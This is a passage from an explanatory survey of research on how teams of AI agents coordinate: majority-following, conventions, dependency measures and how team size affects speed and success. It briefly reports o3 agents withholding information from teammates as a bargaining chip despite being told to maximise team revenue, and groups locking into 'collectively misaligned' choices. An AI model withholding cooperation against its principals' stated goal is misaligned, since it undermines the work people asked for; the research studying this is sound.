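A single value per agent also loses more information in a larger team. Nine agents that each respond to agent A with a strength of 0.1 add 0.9 to its dependency value, while one agent that responds to agent B with a strength of 0.8 adds only 0.8 to B's. Agent A may therefore rank higher although it has no strong influence on any single agent. More admissible actions also complicate the calculation, since each pair of agents has 120 derivatives to combine with 30 actions, compared with 20 for five actions.

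Chen and colleagues leave to future work larger teams, more admissible actions, ways to regulate and optimise emergent behaviour, and tests in more practical settings. They warn that the findings may not apply to agents with conflicting or hidden objectives.

A month earlier, the same group had published *Shared mental models-based collaboration method in assembly tasks* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2025), which simulates teams assembling an L-shaped structure. Adding agents helped up to an optimal team size and then led to harmful emergent behaviour. The group proposes regulating this behaviour with shared mental models, which combine the individual agents' models. The study concerns team size and shared knowledge, so it doesn't show whether dependency hierarchies persist in larger teams.

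### Changing what an agent believes

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes teams trained by reinforcement learning in which each agent bases its actions on concepts that people can understand, such as a teammate's position. An evaluator can test whether a concept causally affects the team's performance by overwriting it and seeing whether the team does worse. This method can show whether the team has learned to coordinate, which information about teammates it relies on and how much coordination the task requires. It can also expose lazy agents.

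The designer has to choose the concepts, so the method could miss coordination that relies on something else. It could also miss an agent that guides the team if another agent can take its place, because overwriting the information about only one of them may have no effect. The evaluator then has to overwrite the information about both at once, and a team of ten agents has 45 possible pairs.

### Information that only the group holds

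Other measures need only a record of what the agents did. They use mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the two robots at the narrow gap each go half the time, knowing either robot's choice alone doesn't help us predict whether exactly one of them will go, but we can tell from both choices together. Information available only from the combination is called synergy.

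Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. This is narrower than the usual definition. A school of fish turning together forms a pattern that no single fish planned, but the direction can be seen from any one fish. The information is therefore mostly redundant, meaning that several members each carry it.

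Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten language-model agents, mainly running GPT-4.1. Each agent proposed a number, and the proposals had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the group overshot in one direction and then the other.

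One of Riedl's tests calculates

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(Xₙ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

Here I stands for mutual information, Vₜ for the group's error in round t and Xₖ,ₜ for agent k's guess, adjusted for the agent's equal share of the target. A positive score means that the group's current error carries more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess carries separately. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data, in which any link between the agents' guesses was accidental.

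The experiment used three prompts, with 200 groups for each. One gave only the rules, another added a persona for each agent, and the third also told the agents to think about what the others might do. After correction for bias, scores were typically above zero under all three prompts. The third prompt produced the most stable coordination and the clearest differences between agents, but it did not significantly improve the success rate. Across the groups, the combination of synergy and redundancy predicted success, but neither did by itself.

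The evidence for synergy comes from pooling hundreds of groups, and the test is much less informative about a single team. Only about 3.5 per cent of the groups had a result that was significant at the usual 5 per cent level, which is no more than we would expect by chance.

The score is also harder to interpret in larger teams because it subtracts redundant information once for each agent. Suppose every agent repeats the same yes-or-no signal, which is equally likely to be yes or no and stays the same in the next round. The score is then 1 − 10 = −9 for ten agents and 1 − 100 = −99 for a hundred. Riedl and Rosas note that the score can be negative even when the team has synergy.

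A full decomposition would separate synergy from redundancy, but it has 4 terms for two agents, 18 for three, 7,579 for five and about 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas consider it intractable for six or more agents. Researchers can instead examine every pair (45 pairs for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred), but this misses synergy that requires three or more agents.

### Leaders among language-model agents

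The gradient method doesn't apply directly to agents that exchange text, because words can't change by small amounts. An evaluator with access to a model's weights could calculate gradients for the numbers that represent each word, but a small change in those numbers usually doesn't correspond to any real message. A more direct test is to delete or replace a message and rerun the recipient several times, because its answers vary.

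Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded 1,902 runs of coding teams with one to sixteen agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. They represented each run as a network with agents and files as nodes, and messages, file writes and file reads as links. No leader emerged in teams left to organise themselves, and naming one agent as coordinator did not make it a hub for messages. The task had more effect on the network's structure. Agents that each held part of a specification formed a dense network, while those working on successive steps of a process formed a sparse one.

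The number of messages an agent sends is a poor guide to its influence. In one set of eight-agent runs, four agents had no part of the specification and had to ask the others for it. Those four sent 62 per cent of the messages.

Destefanis and Aste also collected data from the same configurations twice. The results were almost identical for the step-by-step task, but for the shared specification the two collections gave incompatible estimates of how fast messaging grows with team size. Both collections used the same model, so training could not have caused this difference, although it did cause the one between the robots. An engineer would need to run such a team many times to learn how it usually organises itself.

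Giving one agent real authority may not help either. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that teams of ten did worse when one agent assigned the work than when members shared a forum and had no manager or roles.

Larger teams can stay nearly flat too. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, measured the longest chain of dependencies between agents. It rose from 1.0 with 4 agents to only 2.0 with 64, and in experiments that assigned subtasks by skill it stayed at 1.0 for every team size. Sixty-four agents can be ranked in about 10⁸⁹ ways, but most differences in rank would hardly matter in a team this flat.

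Mixed groups may be more predictable. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) tested models from seven families in naming games, in which agents try to agree on a label although none is correct. The stronger model's label took over, and within each family a model's rank in capability matched its rank in influence. The paper attributes this to stronger models asserting the majority view in their memory more firmly. It leaves open whether testing each model alone for this tendency could predict which agent will steer a group.

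## How groups settle on one choice, and the size at which they stop

A group can agree without a leader if each agent tends to pick whatever most of the others have picked. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether language-model agents behave this way when it doesn't matter which option they pick. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

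Each group consisted of copies of one model, and the study covered ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Half the agents started with option "k" and half with option "z". At each step, a program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' current choices and asked it to choose an option. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, no instruction to follow the majority and no reward for agreeing. The options were meaningless letters because models strongly prefer some words, such as "yes" over "no". The program also swapped the letters at random to cancel any remaining preference.

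In groups of 50, with about ten updates per agent, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but didn't reach it in time. In another test, 150 Llama agents repeatedly split into factions according to their choices, until the groups were small enough to agree. One group of 25 quickly became unanimous.

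### The majority force

The lead, m, is the number of agents choosing k minus the number choosing z, divided by the size of the group. If 30 of 50 agents choose k, m is 0.2. The probability that an agent picks k is then approximately

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0. The majority force β measures how strongly the group's most popular option attracts an agent. The table compares several values of β with an agent that copies a random member of the group.

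| How the agent chooses | Chance of picking k if 60% of the group has | Chance of picking k if 80% of the group has |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (at random) | 50% | 50% |
| β = 0.8 | 58% | 72% |
| Copies a random member | 60% | 80% |
| β = 1.2 | 62% | 81% |
| β = 3 | 77% | 97% |

The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went slightly against small majorities. But it didn't fit Llama 3 70B's choices well with two of the five prompt wordings tested.

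Physicists use the same formula in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and all the others pull on it equally. A high β corresponds to a low temperature, at which the atoms line up. *Opinion dynamics*, a review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), describes how researchers often represent two-way opinions as atoms of this kind. The equal pull is a mean-field approximation for most real magnets, but each agent here does see the whole group.

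### Why agreement needs a strong enough force

An agent that picks k with probability P(m) contributes 2P(m) − 1 = tanh(βm) to the lead on average. The lead is therefore steady, apart from random fluctuations, when

m = tanh(βm)

Suppose β is 0.8. For any positive x, tanh(x) is smaller than x, so tanh(0.8m) is smaller than 0.8m, which is smaller than m. Every lead shrinks, and the only solution is m = 0, an even split.

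If β is 1.2, a lead of m = 0.1 produces choices with an average lead of tanh(0.12) = 0.119, so the majority grows. It stops growing at m ≈ 0.66, where 83 per cent of the agents hold one option and 17 per cent the other. An even split also solves m = tanh(βm), but it is unstable because any small lead grows. This happens only when β is above 1, because β is the slope of tanh(βm) at m = 0.

Unanimity needs a stronger force. When the majority is large, about e^(−2β) of the agents dissent at any time, so a group of N has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters. This number falls to one when

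β = ½ ln N

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia derive the same threshold by comparing the remaining gap to unanimity with the typical fluctuations in the lead. The threshold is about 1.2 for 10 agents, 2.0 for 50 and 3.5 for 1,000. The time to reach unanimity grows only logarithmically with the group's size above the threshold but exponentially below it, so a large group below it would in practice never become unanimous.

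### The measured limits

For most of the models, β fell and the threshold rose as the group grew. The critical group size is the size at which the two are equal.

| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not reached at 1,000 |

There is little evidence for the largest groups. For example, the time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from a single run. Across the models, the limit on group size rose roughly exponentially with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

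The "human scale" in the study's title refers to Dunbar's number, a debated estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain, given in the study as about 200. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) cautions that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while the agents in the study saw only a list of choices.

All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones behave differently. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500 and found that the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly as the groups grew. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) found no decline in Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek's chat model, and concluded that these models have no finite limit.

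That conclusion depends on what counts as agreement. Itkin puts the limit where β falls to 1, which is enough for a majority to form but not for unanimity. DeepSeek's β was about 1.9, so by the stricter threshold its limit would be about 45 agents. In a group of 1,000, the formula predicts that about 973 agents would hold the majority choice at any time and 27 the other. That majority would be large enough to decide a vote, but not to meet a requirement that every agent use the same file format.

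The looser threshold also raises the estimates for older models. Itkin puts the limit at about 900 agents for GPT-4o and 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, but doesn't claim that these figures match the earlier ones.

### Failing to see the majority or failing to follow it

Itkin argues that the limit comes from perception. The agents always followed a strong majority of 75 to 25 per cent, regardless of the list's length. But GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 got worse at detecting a weak majority as the list grew. When Itkin added the tally of choices to GPT-4o's prompt, the decline disappeared.

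De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether the models could count by asking them for the most frequent letter in a sequence. On nearly balanced sequences of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 76 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo 75 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo counted at least as well as the other two, although its groups couldn't agree even with 50 agents. They concluded that the limit comes from the social nature of the prompt, not just from poor counting.

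The two explanations predict different behaviour. If perception is the problem, a tally should remove the limit. A large group that starts with a clear majority should also keep it, because agents can see a strong majority in a list of any length. If agents are instead less inclined to follow the majority in a larger group, a tally shouldn't help. A group that started out unanimous would then still drift towards an even split if it were far above its limit.

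The tally result favours the perception explanation, but another of Itkin's tests complicates it. When the prompt asked GPT-4o only which option was more common, its answers did not get worse as the list grew. Itkin counts this as support for the explanation, but if GPT-4o was given only the list, the result suggests that it could find the majority when asked. Perhaps GPT-4o can count a long list but doesn't do so reliably when asked for an opinion, and the tally means it doesn't have to. This would fit both studies, though GPT-4o is the only model with a declining force that received the tally.

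### Groups that settle against their own leaning

De Marzo told Öz that individually aligned agents can settle into "stable, collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". The evidence comes from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, who replaced the meaningless letters with 100 pairs of opposing positions, mostly political. Agents now had preferences, so the formula needed a second number, the bias h:

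P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

A bias of 0.2 has the same effect on an agent as an extra 0.2 in the lead of its preferred option. A majority for the other option can still last if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, this limit is 0.27. If h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group picks its preferred option 69 per cent of the time. But if the group starts out nearly unanimous for the other option, about 94 per cent of the agents will go on supporting it. If h is 0.3, the group returns to the option its members prefer.

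De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested nine models in groups of 50. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs on which groups stayed with the option they leaned against from those on which they returned to the one they favoured. Groups running Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on the option they leaned against in more than 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. Gemma groups always settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels". They also settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split, but when 90 per cent of the agents started with the second option, the group stayed with it in virtually all runs.

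A temporary intervention can push a group into such a state. On the gender pair, 35 stubborn agents that never changed their choice flipped a group of 50, and the group did not flip back after the stubborn agents left. On the energy pair, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. For a group with β = 2 and no bias, the theory gives a tipping point of about 19 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones. In some cases fewer than 10 per 100 were enough.

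The phrase "purely through conformity" overstates the result, because conformity keeps a group in the misaligned state but usually doesn't put it there. In these experiments, the researchers set the starting majority or added the stubborn agents, though a chance lead could be enough if the bias is very small. "Misaligned" means only that the group went against its members' own leaning, which isn't necessarily the better choice. One of the pairs, for example, is coffee and tea.

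The result still matters for evaluation because testing agents one at a time would not reveal that the group can get stuck. Larger groups may be slightly more at risk. In the tests with up to 500 agents, which covered three of the pairs, the bias tended to shrink as the group grew.

### Adding right answers

In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) quotes De Marzo, who says the original setup had "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". De Marzo expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier, but warns against reading the result as evidence that agents can collaborate on complex tasks. Following a majority doesn't require agents to divide up work or reason about what others intend.

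Dolan also describes a later study by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia in which the questions had right answers. Models had to say, for example, which of two lines was as long as a reference line. Alone, they were always right, but they began to give the wrong answer when the prompt stated that a group had chosen it. The effect was stronger when the prompt described the group as scientists or judges rather than children or chatbots. The wrong majority existed only in the prompt, so the study doesn't show that a real group of these models would ever form one. The models' choices also had no practical consequences.

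### Conventions among agents that remember

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, but its prompt didn't mention the larger group.

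Groups of 24 agents settled on a single name with all four models tested. Three of the models needed no more than about 15 rounds, each with as many meetings as agents. Groups of 200 running Llama 3 70B also reached agreement, although the same model's limit was about 30 agents in the list experiment. The critical group size therefore depends on how agents interact as well as on the model. In the naming game, an agent has at most five meetings to consider, however large the group, which fits the perception explanation. But the rewards and the memory could also explain the difference.

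The groups favoured some names even when single agents did not. Llama 3.1 70B agents with no memory, choosing between the names Q and M, picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with no preference. Yet all 40 groups settled on M. The preference appeared once agents could remember earlier rounds. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, picked M next 85 per cent of the time. With the names reversed in its memory, an agent picked Q only 45 per cent of the time.

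Claude 3.5 Sonnet's groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs. This is weaker evidence of a shared preference, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

### How many committed agents it takes

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started groups with full agreement on one name and added committed agents that always used the other name. The table shows how many committed agents it took to make the rest switch.

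| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent, but it varied between these models. The lowest non-zero threshold comes from a slightly different test, in which Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five, which probably makes an old convention easier to displace. Since each model's threshold comes from one group size, the results don't show whether a group ten times as large would need ten times as many committed agents.

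### Larger groups with more certain outcomes

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the group in the same game. They could simulate thousands of agents by drawing choices from a stored table of each model's probabilities. When agents chose between two words, larger groups were more predictable. For example, GPT-4o agents showed no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups increasingly settled on "African".

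| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group chance matches mostly cancel out, so the word that the agents' responses slightly favour wins. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

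A single agent's preference can still be a poor guide to that outcome. Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With the pairs "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", large Llama groups often reached no agreement. For "less"/"more", the mathematical model of very large groups explains this by showing that unanimity on either word is unstable, so a few agents using the other word are enough to break it up. Such a group would stay divided even though none of its members has a long list to read.

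## When adding agents helps a task and when it hurts

A team can finish a task sooner than one agent only if its members can work at the same time. Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing, gives the largest possible speed-up for a task of fixed size. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel and the rest must run in sequence, n agents are faster than one by a factor of at most

S(n) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

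If 90 per cent of the work can run in parallel, 10 agents finish 5.3 times as fast as one agent, and 100 agents only 9.2 times as fast. No team can reach 10 times, because the sequential tenth of the work takes just as long however many agents there are.

The law leaves out the coordination cost. Suppose each pair of agents that communicates adds a delay c, measured as a fraction of the time one agent would need for the whole task. If everyone communicates with everyone else, a team of n has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the speed-up becomes

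S(n) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n + c × n(n − 1)/2)

If one member coordinates and the others communicate only with it, there are just n − 1 pairs. The table uses p = 0.9 and an invented delay of 0.1 per cent per pair.

| Agents | No coordination cost | All pairs communicate | Everyone communicates with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
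| 100 | 9.2 | 0.2 | 4.8 |

When all pairs communicate, the speed-up peaks at 10 agents, and a team of 43 or more takes longer than a single agent. The peak lies near the cube root of p/c, so if each delay were a thousand times smaller relative to the task, the fastest team would be only about ten times as large. With a coordinator, the speed-up peaks at 30 agents.

Gustafson's law describes tasks that grow with the team. If 100 agents spend a tenth of their running time on sequential work and the rest working in parallel, they do 0.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1 times as much work as one agent would in the same time. The law suits searches, because extra agents can look in extra places.

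### How closely language-model teams follow the law

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five language-model agents. Each team had to complete 20 programming subtasks, such as writing the functions of a mathematics library, and each subtask had its own tests. The task versions ranged from the most parallel, in which 18 subtasks were independent of one another, to the most sequential, in which 16 depended on each other.

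When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the speed-ups followed the order the law predicts. Teams gained most on the parallel tasks, less on the mixed ones and almost nothing on the sequential ones. But the law gave only an upper limit on the size of the speed-ups. Even on the parallel tasks, teams running GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of that limit, while those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short.

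In a second experiment, the agents had to decide among themselves who would do what. The table compares the medians over all runs.

| | Work assigned in advance | Agents chose their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The self-organising teams were typically slower than one agent working alone. Their members edited the same file at the same time, replaced files a teammate had finished, and started subtasks whose prerequisites weren't ready. They also spent more rounds exchanging messages without completing anything. Their one advantage was that a fast agent could take over work a slow one hadn't reached.

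On sequential tasks with work assigned in advance, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but finished 1.13 times as fast. In the self-organising teams, token use rose with team size but speed did not. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest testing Gunther's Universal Scalability Law, since it includes coordination overhead and allows performance to fall as a team grows.

### One agent against four kinds of team

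In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured success instead of speed. They compared a single agent with four team architectures. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, which is the closest to a self-organising one, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets agents send some messages directly to each other.

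The study used nine language models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now more than a year old. It tested five architectures with all nine models on four benchmarks and with eight models on the other two, for a total of 260 configurations. Teams in the main runs had at most four agents. Every architecture had the same total budget, on average 4,800 tokens per attempt, so larger teams had fewer tokens for each agent.

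The table shows how two kinds of team changed the success rate relative to a single agent. A change of −70 per cent on the planning benchmark, for example, means the success rate fell from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent.

| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 5 | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 3 | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
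| WorkBench (office tasks) | 16 | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 7 | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 2 | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 4 | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams gained 74.5 per cent on financial analysis, 9.2 per cent on web research and 5.6 per cent on office tasks. They lost 5.4 per cent on software repairs and 41.5 per cent on planning. Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3 per cent, so whether a team helps depends largely on the task.

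The records of individual runs suggest why. To make a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall, in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could see the inventory, so two of them had nothing useful to do. In the financial tasks, by contrast, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed the effect on operations, whereas a single agent ran out of turns before covering all three in depth.

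Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised ones, 5.1 in hybrid ones and 4.4 in centralised ones. These factors estimate, from the record of each run, how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused. They can't be ratios of failed tasks, because single agents already failed more than half the time. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate.

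The amplification factor also did not significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for the other measures. Centralised teams overlooked previously established facts in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 24.1 per cent for independent teams, which is more direct evidence that central checking catches some mistakes.

### Choosing a team without predicting its score

The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts the success rate from the language model's capability, the task and measures of coordination. Its cross-validated R² was 0.373, so it explained about 37 per cent of the variance in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting. Its typical error was still √(1 − 0.373), or 79 per cent, of the error from predicting the average every time. A much simpler model with only capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360,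 so measuring messages, overhead and errors improved the predictions very little.

Yet the full model picked the best of the five architectures for 87 per cent of the configurations left out, compared with 54 per cent for a model based on capability alone and 20 per cent for random choice. The model can choose correctly even when its predicted success rates are wrong, because the choice depends only on how the architectures rank. For example, if it predicts 30 per cent success for a single agent and 50 per cent for a centralised team, and the true rates are 55 and 75 per cent, both predictions are 25 points too low, but the team is still the better choice.

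The 87 per cent figure applies to benchmarks that were already in the model's training data with other configurations. Reusing the architecture that had done best on the same benchmark might work nearly as well, and would be a harder baseline to beat than random choice. The model was poor at predicting success rates on a benchmark left out of its training data, which is the situation an engineer faces with a new kind of task.

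Kim and colleagues also propose as a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. On the software-repair and command-line benchmarks, the rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. In the table's averages, however, centralised teams lost almost a fifth on command-line tasks, even though single agents succeeded only 34.4 per cent of the time, and decentralised teams gained slightly on office tasks, even though single agents succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time.

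### More tools for each agent

Each new tool gives an agent more admissible actions, so the comparison between benchmarks is also relevant to larger action spaces. In the statistical analysis, the number of tools interacted with a team's efficiency (coefficient −0.096, p = 0.002). The researchers interpret this as a penalty on teams in tool-heavy tasks. A team has to divide its token budget among its agents, which may leave each one too few tokens to handle many tools.

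The evidence for this penalty is weak. The data cover only six different numbers of tools, one per benchmark, and the result is no longer significant once the analysis treats configurations from the same benchmark as related. The coefficient's negative sign is also puzzling, because single agents have the highest efficiency, and a negative coefficient by itself implies that their advantage shrinks as the number of tools grows. A separate term for overhead multiplied by the number of tools has the expected sign but isn't significant (p = 0.21).

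The raw results don't clearly show that teams do worse with more tools either. Compared with a single agent, teams did worst on the benchmark with four tools. On the benchmark with sixteen, the four kinds of team ranged from 11 per cent worse to 6 per cent better. But the benchmarks differ in much more than the number of tools, so a fair test would give the same teams the same task with 4, 16 and 64 tools.

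### Performance that rises and then falls

A side experiment in the same study varied the number of agents from one to nine. Teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams running Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. The researchers also estimate that the number of turns grows roughly as the 1.7th power of team size, from 7.2 turns for one agent to about 157 for ten. A budget of 4,800 tokens would then allow about 670 tokens per turn for one agent and about 31 for ten. The researchers conclude that teams face a hard limit at three or four agents, but this limit follows from the fixed budget, and a team with more tokens might not face it.

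In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight agents take turns discussing an exam question for three rounds, after which the first agent gave the answer. Because each agent read everything the others had written, total token use grew roughly as the square of the number of agents. With small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy only fell as the team grew, while with models of about 70 billion it often rose and then fell.

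A long conversation could confuse a model, so Li and colleagues added neutral filler to keep its length the same for every team size. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 61 per cent with two agents to 73 per cent with four, then fell to 65 per cent with eight. They conclude that coordination, rather than length, causes the decline. Filler may be easier to ignore than a teammate's mistaken argument, but that difference is consistent with their explanation.

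The figures are rough, however, because the test used 17 questions per subject and repeated each three times. The fall from 73 to 65 per cent amounts to four answers out of 51. The pattern also wasn't universal. In philosophy, Llama 3.1 70B got worse and then partly recovered at eight agents, because enough of them repeated the correct answer to outweigh the earlier confusion.

Adding agents can raise a team's total output even as each member contributes less. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) divided 100 pieces of information among language-model agents. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces, most of which its teammates held. Asking and sharing carried no penalty, and the researchers told every agent to maximise the team's revenue. Over 20 rounds, an ideally cooperative team of ten could complete about 200 tasks and a team of twenty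 about 400. The table shows the share of these totals that five of the eight models reached.

| Model | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.0% | 50.9% |
| o3-mini | 51.4% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 20.4% |
| o3 | 17.2% | 18.4% |

The share fell for six of the eight models and rose slightly for the other two. The paper reports much larger drops, such as from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these compare two different measures. The figure for ten agents is the share of ready tasks that the agents submitted, while the figure for twenty is the number of completed tasks divided by 400. The Gemini teams completed 161 tasks with ten agents and 293 with twenty, so adding agents helped the team. Only DeepSeek-R1's teams completed no more tasks with twenty agents than with ten, and their results varied widely between runs.

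Some models fell short because they didn't share information, even though sending messages carried no penalty. Teams of ten o3 agents reached 17 per cent of the maximum, but 95 per cent when a program answered every request for them. In their private notes, o3 agents often treated information as something to bargain with, although they gained nothing by withholding it.

### Fixed roles, coordinators and shared task lists

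In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number of agents in a software team from 1 to 32. Across eight web-development tasks, each agent used the fewest tokens on average in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams.

The number of tokens per agent doesn't measure software quality, so the low at eight agents doesn't show that teams of eight write the best software. Total tokens rose with every increase in team size, and an agent might use few tokens because it has little to do. The rise beyond eight agents is more informative because each agent uses more tokens even though its share of the work is smaller. We would expect this if coordination takes up a growing part of the effort.

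As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose giving each agent a fixed role and having a coordinator assign the work, with direct messages only where one agent's work depends on another's. In a team of 32, linking every pair takes 496 links, while linking every member to a coordinator within the team takes 31. On five development tasks, the method completed 84 per cent of the required functions, compared with 51 per cent for MetaGPT, an older system that also assigns roles. It used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long, which may explain part of the gain. In a comparison with Claude Code, a single coding agent, the method completed 85.7 per cent and Claude Code 82.0 per cent. The method used about the same number of tokens but took a third longer.

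These comparisons didn't vary the size of the structured team, so they don't test whether the remedy delays the point at which extra agents stop helping. The structured team is also no longer self-organising, because the coordinator directs the other agents.

Teams keep more of the benefit of adding agents when they share a task list. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) gave teams of five agents a graph that records the subtasks, their dependencies, and who is working on each. Any agent can claim a subtask that is ready or propose a new one, and a lead agent approves changes that affect the whole team.

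| Average per run | Shared task graph | Team with a leader | Team without a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| Tokens | 148,000 | 379,000 | 419,000 |
| Times an agent overwrote a teammate's work | 4.3 | 22.8 | 35.4 |

The difference in accuracy between the shared graph and the leaderless team could be due to chance, but the shared graph used far fewer tokens and led to much less overwritten work. When the lead fixed the graph at the start and nobody could change it, accuracy fell to 58 per cent. The agents evidently discovered much of the task's structure while working on it. The study did not test larger teams.

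Instructions alone can sometimes make a team more productive. Yadav and colleagues told agents to request all the information they needed, send what others requested and submit each task as soon as it was ready. This roughly doubled the output of ten-agent teams running GPT-5 mini, but hardly changed the output of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already behaved this way.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

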